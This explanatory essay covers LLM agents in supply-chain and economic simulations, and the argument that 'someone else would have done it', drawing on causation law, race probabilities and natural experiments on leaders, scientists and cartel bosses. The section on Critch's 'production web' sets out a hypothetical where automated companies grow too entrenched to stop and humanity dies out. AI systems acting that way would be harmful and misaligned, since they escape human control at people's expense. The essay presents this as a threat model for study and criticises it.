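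Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, measured the forgetting directly, in a version of the game where a typhoon may close a port. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 took account of between 47% and 90% of the goods on order, depending on the model and its place in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took account of at most 27%, and in two of the four positions it ordered more when more was already coming. In normal weather, all four models still had lower costs than a formula that imitates Sterman's players. None did as well as a simple stock rule tuned to the game, although Terra came within 4%.

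Sol, Opus and Sonnet also overreacted to the first typhoon warning, which gave a 50% chance that the port would close. They ordered about two to three times as much extra stock as a rule that orders enough to cover the expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, even though the port supplied only the importer. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's extra orders used up the importer's stock when it could not be replaced. On average the warning raised costs in every AI-run chain, but the increase was clear only for Opus and Sonnet. Joo and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting and did not test people, who might also have over-ordered.

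The models can also be erratic. Long and colleagues ran the same game 30 times, with the same demand and instructions. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. With Qwen-3, differences between runs were small at the retailer but grew towards the factory and over time. Asking Qwen-3 for each order up to 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, so the problem seems to lie in how the model makes decisions rather than in occasional slips. A spending limit, which stops an agent from panic-buying, cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Human teams also differ widely, but a team can't replay the game without remembering the first attempt, so it is hard to say whether people are more consistent.

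This affects how far one can trust the tests. When Amar (2026) reran a similar game with GPT-6 Luna for *MANGO Arena*, the measured swing in one supplier's orders went from 8 times that of customer demand to 134 times. A fire at the supplier seemed to make the factory's orders far more volatile in one set of runs but made hardly any difference in the other. Many published tests of AI agents use only a few runs, so the small differences they find between models mean little.

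### Writing down the problem and carrying on

Beer game players who forget their orders do not know what they are doing wrong, but AI agents often recognize their mistake and keep making it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), 16 leading models bought stock for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning, the model read the records and its own notes, then placed orders. If it delivered too little to a restaurant, the restaurant gradually ordered less.

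Only three of the 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. The rule made $6,412 over the 90 days, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. A program that followed experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795.

Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely. In 136 cases a model wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that estimate. In 323 runs, customers would cut their orders after short deliveries. The models noted the connection in 69 of those runs, but they then protected all their customers within three days in only 12 of the 69. The researchers also replayed some episodes in which a model had noted that it needed more stock, and this time they placed the orders. The business did better, so the model had been right that it needed more stock.

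Some models attributed their difficulties to the customers, as Sterman's players had. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not start protecting customers from shortages until day 71. A run by Gemini 4 Argon went much better. It had protected two customers since day 2. By day 10, their orders had held up while the other four customers' orders had fallen by about half, and the model responded that morning by protecting those four as well. It had in effect run a small experiment and acted on the result, which is a good way to steer a poorly understood system.

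Agents that run whole companies have similar trouble. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), only three of 12 models consistently ended a simulated year with more than the $200,000 they started with. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) simulated 500 days at a start-up and found that models still struggled to plan for the long term while adapting to change. Both tests date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better. Success in one simulation is also weak evidence of success in another. Sonnet 5.5 lost the most from the typhoon warnings, but it earned the most in *CoffeeBench* (2026), where six AI-run farms, roasters and shops negotiate with one another.

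### Trying out policies on simulated people

Governments can rarely test a tax on real people before adopting it, so researchers are building simulated populations to test it on. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households to copy recorded household behaviour and placed them in a model of a national economy. The distribution of their spending overlapped with the real distribution by 94.9%, and the model's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output and consumption. The model was much worse at predicting how individual households would change their working hours, and at predicting sudden economic changes like the one in 2020.

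Mi and colleagues then asked a language model to choose taxes. Simulated GDP during an epidemic was about 10% higher when the model could first test its ideas in the simulation than when it chose without testing. This gain may not carry over to a real economy, because the simulated households had learned from behaviour under past policies, and real households may behave differently under new ones (the Lucas critique).

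Other projects use language models to simulate the people in the system. In *SimCity* (2025), they play households, firms, a central bank and a government, and the simulated city reproduces a checklist of patterns known from real economies. This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because language models were trained on textbooks that describe those patterns. The project's ethics statement warns that the simulation has not been fitted to real data and does not predict reality.

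In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 AI townspeople and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, 5,000 rupees each. About two weeks later, the recipients had spent only 3–4% of the money. Real households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, although studies of people usually follow them for longer. A council that tested a cash grant in this simulation would conclude that it did little for local shops. When the number of tourists rose twelvefold, business revenue more than quadrupled, but wages hardly moved and owners changed almost none of their prices.

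Regmi and colleagues found that replacing the underlying language model changed every result they measured, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. The length of the run also mattered, because the ranking of rich and poor agents looked fixed after two weeks but had shifted considerably in a run of 26 weeks.

Simulated people reproduce the direction of an effect better than they reproduce the variation among real people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of language models produced the bullwhip effect, as people do, but their orders varied much less than people's. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models as the managers in published experiments, including Croson and Donohue's, and found that they predicted the effects but missed the distributions. Simulated people could therefore help a council guess whether a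 road charge will reduce traffic. They would be a poor guide to how many people the charge would keep from getting to work, because that depends on people who differ from the average.

### Opponents who adapt and rules that change

*Business Arena* (2026) points out that simplifying a market makes an agent's performance easier to score but removes much of what makes business difficult. In the beer game, customers keep buying eight cases a week however long the shelves stay empty, and no rival brewer competes for them. The restaurants in Bansal and colleagues' simulation cut their orders according to a formula, whereas a real restaurant might threaten to leave to get a discount. *CoffeeBench* restores some of the difficulty by having firms bargain with one another. But the same background model runs the other five firms whichever model is being tested, so a successful model never faces rivals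 that have switched models to beat it.

The rules of a simulation also change only when the programmer changes them. Bansal and colleagues made one supplier unreliable from day 21, but players could not sue the supplier, and no legislature banned the product. In a real economy, people lobby to change the rules while others are still learning them. The programmer's choices can even determine the result in advance, as in Fernández Salguero's planning benchmark.

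These omissions make success in a simulation weak evidence that the same person or AI could steer the real system. Failure is more informative, since someone who cannot manage four simulated firms with a fixed delay is unlikely to manage an industry alone. But failure can also mislead, because simulations leave out much of the help that people who govern real systems get. Dörner's mayors were beginners who governed alone, whereas a real mayor has officials who remember the last housing shortage and residents who complain early about problems.

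## The argument that someone else would have done it

In the simulations, nobody took over if a player stopped, but real actors usually have possible replacements. An engineer who leaves an AI company creates a vacancy, and a company that drops a product leaves its customers to rivals. People in large systems therefore often conclude that their choices make no difference, because someone else would do the same thing. This is partly a factual claim about how the system would react and partly an excuse, and the claim can be true without excusing the choice.

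### Backup causes

The usual way to decide whether an act caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened but for the act. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. It works well when one driver knocks down one cyclist, but it fails when a second cause would have been enough to produce the outcome on its own.

Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal ideas, gives the example of a firing squad. Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Ben would have died without Alice's shot, and also without Cynthia's, so by the but-for test neither of them killed him. This is overdetermination, with both causes operating at once.

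In preemption, a backup cause would have produced the same effect if the actual cause had not. Menzies and Beebee (2024), in *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, describe two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other is ready to fire but holds back after seeing the first pull the trigger. Under the but-for test, the first assassin did not cause the death, since the dictator would have died anyway, although that assassin plainly killed him.

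People who say that someone else would have done it are usually describing preemption, in which one actor causes an outcome before a backup can. If Cynthia has already fatally shot Ben, he would die even if Alice had stayed at home. But if a second assassin is only a backup for the first, the second might hesitate or miss. If the second assassin hits four times in five, the dictator would have had a one-in-five chance of surviving without the first. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs evidence about how reliable the backup is.

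Judges do not accept the but-for result in these cases. Under English and American law, if two people culpably start fires that join and burn down a house, both are liable, even though either fire would have been enough (Moore 2024, *Causation in the Law*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If one fire arrives first and destroys the house, only the person who started that fire is liable.

Some legal theorists justify this with a different test. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough for the outcome, even if another set would also have been enough. Alice's shot passes because, without it, the other facts about her rifle and Ben's position would not have been enough to kill him. A fire that arrives late fails because the house has already burned down.

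Others keep the but-for test and describe the outcome more narrowly. The first fire was necessary for the house to burn down at noon, even if it would have burned down by one o'clock anyway. If the outcome is described narrowly enough, almost anything counts as a cause. Menzies and Beebee cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. The February fire would not have happened without the rain, but most people would say the rain caused the delay and not the fire.

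Whether an actor caused an outcome is therefore a separate question from whether the outcome depended on that actor. The first assassin caused the dictator's death, but the death did not depend on that assassin. "Someone else would have done it" is a claim only about dependence.

### The walk to the restaurant

Some systems may replace missing actors so reliably that it hardly matters who the actors are. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also "agent-agnostic", because whoever is at the front chooses the route for the rest, and different people may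 be at the front at different times.

Critch adds that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one member not to go. The group's agreement may be fragile enough for a new suggestion to change everyone's mind, whereas a single dissenter has to hold out against all the others.

Critch's main example is a story called the "production web", told in several versions. In the first, some companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a self-sufficient network. They sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the companies are too well defended and too essential to stop. They gradually use up things that people need and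 machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

The other versions reach the same ending, although the steps happen in a different order and different actors take them. In the second version, companies automate engineering before management. In the first, companies switch to digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks, whereas in the third, some banks automate to keep up with the companies. Governments in the third version also demand more detailed reports, but countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline in importance. A fourth version begins with automated organisations that bargain online, and machine-run factories start to cover the Earth early in the second year.

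Critch explains this robustness by competition, which acts as a control loop, like a thermostat. A company that keeps its human managers works more slowly than its rivals and loses business, so it either automates or shrinks. The economy returns to its path towards automation even though nobody is aiming for it, much as new drivers kept Stockholm's roads full before the congestion charge.

Such a process may be hard to stop by removing actors but much easier to change by altering the conditions they face, as Stockholm did with its charge. Critch recommends both giving AI systems and companies strong preferences against harming humanity and reducing the competitive pressure on them. Critch also thinks some robust processes are good, such as a well-designed market in which private regulators compete to make AI safer.

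The production web shows how such a process could work, but not how likely it is. Critch wrote the same ending for each version, so their agreement is not evidence that a real economy would end up in the same place by different routes. Competition can also be a weak control loop, since a company with a valuable patent or loyal customers may keep an inefficient way of working for decades.

### A stream running into a valley

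In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further than Critch. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Fortune reported at the time that all three had been researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI.

"The future of AI is already written" argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation". It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain. On this view, people can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

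Their argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Once the earlier ones exist, the next soon follows, which is why several people so often invent the same thing independently. For example, they estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Isolated societies also arrive at similar solutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed separately for over 10,000 years and also had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had similarly suggested in *Convergence* (2010) that if history could run again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

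Barnett and colleagues argue that bans fail when a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American efforts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. AI that replaces human workers would give a very large advantage, so they think somebody will certainly build it. In their view, the only real choice is whether to speed up its development or wait for others to do so.

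They also discuss apparent exceptions. They say governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost. They think human cloning seems to be a real exception, but one that proves little so far, since any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear.

Drago, who founded a rival kind of AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies often fail to use inventions within their reach. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never hitched them to carts. This is good evidence against the idea that technologies arrive in a fixed sequence, though neither society had to compete with neighbours who used carts.

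Drago also argues that people have steered technology deliberately. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it was too expensive to compete, and it became cheap as producers made more of it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they already allow for choice between substitutes. But solar power was not a good substitute for coal until people chose to develop it, so whether a technology has substitutes is partly a matter of choice. Drago hopes people will do the same for AI that assists workers, so that it can compete with AI that replaces them.

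Ilija Lichkovski makes a different objection, that a few people at a few moments have far more influence than everyone else, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983. Small differences at such moments, on this view, would send the history of technology down diverging paths. *Human agency at stake*, an essay by a colleague, summarises this objection and partly rejects it, arguing that the paths tend to meet again, although the delay can be long. Cornelius Drebbel built a steerable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for well over a century.

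### Whether and when

In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how much an outcome depends on a single actor. Suppose five companies are independently trying to build a new kind of AI system, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 96.9%. If one company withdraws, the chance that the other four all fail is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 93.8%. The withdrawal lowers the chance that the system is built by about three percentage points.

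The first withdrawal seems more important to someone who hopes that nobody will build the system, because it doubles the chance of that outcome from 1 in 32 to 1 in 16. Each further withdrawal lowers the chance that someone builds it by twice as much as the one before, and the last lowers it by 50 percentage points. Five companies can therefore be jointly responsible for the whole outcome even if each is correct that its own withdrawal would hardly matter.

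Suppose instead that every company is sure to succeed eventually, and only the date is uncertain. Each would take ten years on average, with exponentially distributed times, so a company that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding in the next month however long it has been trying. One company succeeds at an average rate of 0.1 per year, so five together have a rate of 0.5, and the first success comes after an average of 1/0.5, or 2 years. With four companies, the average is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years.

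| Companies | Chance that anyone succeeds, if each has a 50% chance | Average wait for the first success, if each is sure to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.9% | 2 years |
| 4 | 93.8% | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 75% | 5 years |
| 1 | 50% | 10 years |

In the second case, the chance that some company succeeds within ten years is 99.3% with five companies and 98.2% with four, so one company's withdrawal makes almost no difference to whether the system exists by then. The withdrawal mainly affects when the system is built, since it lowers the chance of success within two years from 63% to 55%.

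The six-month delay is also an average over two very different cases. Four times in five, another company would have succeeded first anyway, so the withdrawal changes nothing. In the remaining cases, the company that withdraws would have been first, and success comes two and a half years later on average. The delay would probably be shorter in a real race, because companies build on their own earlier work and learn from one another, so the runner-up may be only months behind.

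A delay has value if people can use the time. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, points out that faster automation leaves society less time to adapt and prepare. The writer accepts that technology largely shapes society and that delaying new technology means losing lives it would have saved. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation, partly because they expect it to produce medical cures. If the date matters enough to justify speeding up, they can't consistently dismiss arguments for slowing down on the grounds that the date is unimportant.

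### Where the argument breaks

The calculations assume that the companies decide independently, but in a real race some companies may build a system only because a rival is building it. Suppose two companies would both prefer that neither built it, but each will build it if it expects the other to. While both carry on, each can truthfully say that the other will build it anyway, but the other is building it only because it expects the same of its rival. If one stopped and the other believed it had, the other would stop too and the system would not be built. The calculation that assumes independence would still give the system a 50% chance of being built after one of the two companies stopped.

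Dependence can also make a withdrawal matter less. A company that leaves a market leaves behind customers who may attract a new competitor. Or all five companies may face the same technical obstacle, so either all succeed or none does. If the chance of overcoming the obstacle is 50%, the system has a 50% chance of existing whether five companies try or four.

The calculations also assume that the companies are equally capable. If one company has a 90% chance of success and the other four have 10% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93.4%, close to the figure for four equal companies. That chance falls only to 92.7% if one of the weaker companies withdraws, but to 34.4% if the strong one does. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how replaceable any one of them is.

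Drago thinks AI research depends on abilities that few people have. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly added another half a billion. These offers show that Meta thought the researcher was very valuable to the company, but not that the whole field would move much more slowly without that person, since a company might pay that much to get a few months ahead of a rival. Scarce human talent also matters less as AI does more of the research.

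The argument can also seem stronger than it is because people describe the outcome so broadly that nobody's choice seems to affect it. It may be almost impossible to prevent somebody from eventually building AI that can do most jobs, but whether a particular company releases a particular system next spring without further testing may depend on a handful of people. Lawyers can make the opposite mistake when they describe a harm so narrowly that almost anything counts as a cause of it.

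Drago's best objection to the Mechanize essay is that no evidence could refute its claim. If a technology appears, supporters can say it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if it doesn't, they can say the advantage was too small or too little time has passed. The essay's treatment of human cloning comes close to this reasoning. To make the claim testable, supporters would have to say in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage and roughly when they will appear.

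Whether an outcome was inevitable depends on how it is described. Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as an example of a technology too powerful to give up, and many countries did try to build them. But only nine countries have them today, although others could build them. It may have been inevitable that somebody would build a nuclear weapon, but not that every capable country would.

*Water Above the Ocean* makes a similar point about the end of the British Empire. It argues that Britain was too small to keep its colonies for ever, so the United States, Canada and India were all bound to become independent. But Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas in India millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died. Asking only whether the colonies would become independent misses most of what mattered to the people who lived there. *Human agency at stake*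 similarly accepts that automation by AI is inevitable, but holds that people can still decide who owns the technology and who benefits from it.

### Glover's chemical weapons scientist

Even if someone else would have done it, that may not excuse the person who did. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if they refuse. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he cannot dismiss this argument. If taking the job made no difference, its consequences would give no reason to refuse.

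Glover answers that a choice usually has other effects. The scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have considered. Colleagues may think less of weapons work if someone they respect turns it down on principle. The scientist can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Some effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. For example, votes for a small party can persuade more people that it is worth voting for. A public refusal could start a spiral among scientists, though it is hard to predict when one will begin.

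Glover also considers harms too small for anyone to notice. In one example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, and this time each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Each claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet all the villagers go hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person who contributes is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice.

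Glover does not apply this rule to sharp thresholds, such as an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. In the race between the five companies, whether anyone ever builds the system is a threshold, and one company's withdrawal may well not change it. The date it is built is a matter of degree, so a company that brings it forward by six months is responsible for the effects of those six months.

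These replies don't always defeat the excuse. Glover admits that a scientist with a large family to support, little influence and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Some people would still refuse, in the spirit of the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can decline to take part in a lie even if the lie rules the world. Glover admires such people but objects that their wish to stay blameless may harm others.

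Many people disagree with Glover and think that what a person does matters, as well as what difference it makes. The law can similarly hold someone liable for starting a fire that burned down a house, even though another fire would have destroyed it anyway. Drago compares blaming incentives for one's choices to saying one was only following orders. On this view, the assassin who shot the dictator is responsible for the killing, however certain it was that the other assassin would have fired.

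## What happened when leaders, scientists and crime bosses were removed

Accidents sometimes let researchers test whether someone else would have stepped in. When a president's plane crashes or a scientist dies in mid-career, they can see how much changes. Because a successor usually fills the position, they are measuring the difference between one holder and the next, rather than the effect of leaving the position empty.

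To measure a leader's effect, researchers need departures that happen by chance, because the causes of most departures also affect what happens next. In *Leaders*, a university lecture, Olken (2012) gives the example of American presidents, who are more likely to lose elections when the economy is doing badly. Recessions usually end no matter who is in office, so growth would tend to pick up after a defeat even if presidents had no influence at all. A president's fatal heart attack has no such link with the economy. Economists call it a natural experiment because it changes who is in charge almost at random.

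### National leaders

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, traced 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and 57 of those deaths had enough data for a before-and-after comparison. They left out assassinations because the troubles that lead to a murder may also affect the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, ignoring the year of the death.

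"Do Leaders Matter?" tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction, after a leader died in office, since a successor may be better or worse. Any two five-year growth averages will differ by chance. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the variance of a five-year average is 6²/5, or 7.2, and the variance of the gap between two such averages is twice that, or 14.4. If leaders matter, replacing one with an unrelated successor adds 2θ² to the variance of the gap, where θ is the effect on annual growth of one standard deviation in leader quality. The gaps around the deaths had a variance 31% higher than chance would produce, so 2θ² is about 4.5 and θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year.

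That is a large effect. A country growing at 3.5% a year doubles its income in 20 years, while one growing at 2% takes 35. But the average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero because improvements and declines cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that leaders make no difference.

Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique it averaged −7.7% under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash, and 2.4% afterwards. These are among the most dramatic of the 57 cases, and many others show no visible change. The overall result is more convincing because Jones and Olken also ran the test on false dates, five or six years before the real deaths, and found nothing unusual, and because past growth did not predict when leaders would die.

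The effect came from autocrats, among whom a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. It was strongest where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. This might be because parliaments and courts limit what a democratic leader can do, or because voters and parties choose successors who resemble their predecessors. The test can't separate these explanations, but either would make the leader replaceable. It also can't rule out that democratic leaders' deaths had a small effect, and under two other classifications of democracy, one of the two statistical tests did find some effect.

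The deaths show that leaders matter in general, but not how much credit any one of them deserves. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank study, makes this point and tries to estimate each leader's contribution separately. This is much harder because economic growth under any one leader depends a great deal on luck.

Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, also studied assassinations, by comparing attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. Political conditions may explain why someone tries to kill a leader, but whether the leader dies often depends on small accidents. In November 1939, Adolf Hitler ended a speech in Munich early to catch a train, because fog had ruled out flying back to Berlin. Thirteen minutes later, a bomb wrecked the platform where he had been speaking.

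One study covers 298 assassination attempts on leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded (Reason, *Kill Joy*). A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Assassinations had little effect in democracies (History News Network, *Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies*). A failed attempt can also change a country, for instance by giving the survivor a reason to crack down, so some of the 13-point difference may come from the failed attempts rather than the deaths.

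### Star scientists

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. The study used software that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. It compared those subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists had not died.

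After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase from everyone else was enough to offset their decline. The subfield's total output rose by about 5%, though the margin of error includes no change.

Most of the people who filled the gap came from other fields and had published little or nothing in the subfield before; few were the star's old competitors. They worked on the subfield's central topics but brought different ideas. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite such work did not increase. The newcomers' work was also unusually influential. Among scientists who had never worked with the star, the number of papers in the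 top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

So the star scientists were replaceable in terms of how many papers a subfield produced, but not in terms of which ideas those papers pursued. Even the change in ideas was moderate, since the new papers seldom overturned what researchers in the subfield already believed.

The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away on purpose. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three edited journals. The influx of outsiders was concentrated in the subfields of the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such eminent scientists. Fewer outsiders came where the star's collaborators formed a close network or held positions that let them control money or publication. These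 comparisons between subfields are weaker evidence than the main result, since the subfields may differ in other ways.

The study does not show that science would benefit from losing its stars. It measured what happened after stars had already made their main contributions, so it cannot show what a subfield would have looked like if they had never entered it. In Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, Graff Zivin said that stars are very good for science and that some of the newcomers will become the next arbiters of taste. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields such as particle physics, where a few enormous teams do most of the work.

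### Crime bosses

Between December 2006 and December 2010, Mexican forces captured or killed 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants of the country's main drug cartels. They did not choose the times and places at random. For example, a boss may be easier to find when the cartel is already splitting, in which case violence would have risen even without his removal. To account for this, *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) compares each municipality where forces removed someone with a weighted average of others that had followed the same trend in homicides until then.

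In the six months after a leader's removal, homicides of men aged 15 to 39, which closely track drug killings, were 31–37% higher than expected. Homicides among the rest of the population were about 34% higher. In neighbouring municipalities, homicides of people other than men aged 15 to 39 rose by 30–34% in the second six months after the removal. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened. The main estimate for leaders relies on only 13 municipalities, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

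Calderón and colleagues give several reasons why violence might rise after a cartel boss is removed. Cartel members fight over the succession, and rival cartels attack while the cartel is weak. Local gangs that the boss had kept in line turn to kidnapping and extortion. The cartel may also attack the state, perhaps to show that it can resist or to get a rival blamed. The first two reasons apply only if the boss's position is worth having. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* points out that the drug trade is so lucrative that a boss's removal creates an opportunity for people inside and outside the cartel.

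Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, reached similar conclusions with a different method but found that the rise in homicides lasted longer. They also found that the first major military operations of the drug war did not by themselves increase homicides, which makes it more likely that the captures caused the rise. Research summarised in Mexico Violence's *Kingpin Strategy* suggests that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them.

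Higher violence does not show whether the drug trade carried on. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, provides some evidence on this, though from crackdowns in general rather than the removal of particular bosses. Dell compared towns where the National Action Party (PAN), which was leading the campaign against the cartels, narrowly won or narrowly lost the election for mayor. Chance largely determines who wins a very close election, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar. The towns the party won had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people each year. Over 85% of all drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another, and the increase was concentrated in the places most valuable to traffickers.

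Dell then used a map of the road network to predict where traffickers would go if they avoided the towns that the party had just won. The value of drugs seized rose by 18% in towns on a newly predicted route, so at least some of the trade had moved rather than stopped. Dell can't say how much moved and how much ended, but Mexican heroin's share of the American market grew during the crackdown.

A recent case looks similar so far. On 22 February 2026, Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, or "El Mencho", the founder and leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Within hours, more than 370 violent incidents broke out in 25 states (Díaz-Cayeros, 2026, *What the CJNG Response to El Mencho's Death Reveals About Cartel Organisational Capacity*). In June, the security minister said that the cartel's regional leaders were still in place (Corona, 2026, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho"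 con facción "Los Chapitos"*).

The succession took longer to settle. In July, Bonello, Dittmar and colleagues (2026) still doubted that the cartel had a new boss, in *The InSight Take*. By August, El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, held absolute power, according to Sanchez (2026) in *A seis meses de la muerte de "El Mencho"*. Alcántara Contreras (2026) wrote in *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?* that an American report had found the cartel avoided an internal split.

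Observers disagree about how much the killing damaged the cartel. Courrier international's *Mexique : que reste-t-il du Cártel Jalisco Nouvelle Génération ?* (2026) describes it as apparently weakened by arrests and operations, while InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026) predicts that it will keep expanding. The minister said El Mencho had also been the cartel's direct link to a faction of the rival Sinaloa cartel. A successor may not inherit that relationship.

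Insurgent and terrorist leaders may be harder to replace than cartel bosses. Calderón and colleagues cite a study by Patrick Johnston, who compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders. After successful attempts, insurgencies were more likely to end and attacks became less frequent. Bryan Price found that terrorist groups were more likely to collapse if they had lost a leader. Other researchers have found little benefit from such removals, so the difference is not settled. It is plausible, though, because cartels attract most of their recruits with money, which a new boss can offer as easily as the old one.

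### Inventions with more than one inventor

Few inventors die just before they finish, so their deaths rarely show whether an invention depended on them. Researchers instead look for people who invented the same thing independently. If two people did so within weeks of each other, losing either one would probably have delayed the invention by only those weeks.

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, independently found the same way to make aluminium cheaply. They dissolved aluminium oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passed an electric current through the solution. Chemists had long known that aluminium was common but very hard to extract, and new generators had recently made large currents affordable for anyone working on the problem.

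The telephone is a less clear case. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent in Washington, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a similar invention the same day. People still argue over whether Bell borrowed from Gray's document. Without Bell, somebody would probably have built a telephone soon. But Gray might not have hurried to sell it, because he then saw little commercial value in sending speech by wire and was more interested in sending several telegraph messages down one wire.

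The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases, most with two discoverers and two with nine. Merton thought many discoveries with a single known discoverer also fit this pattern, because scientists often abandon their work when a rival publishes first. Great scientists were still important. Merton counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that others also made independently, and it took about 30 people to make them all. Kelvin would have been much easier to replace in any one of these discoveries than in all of them.

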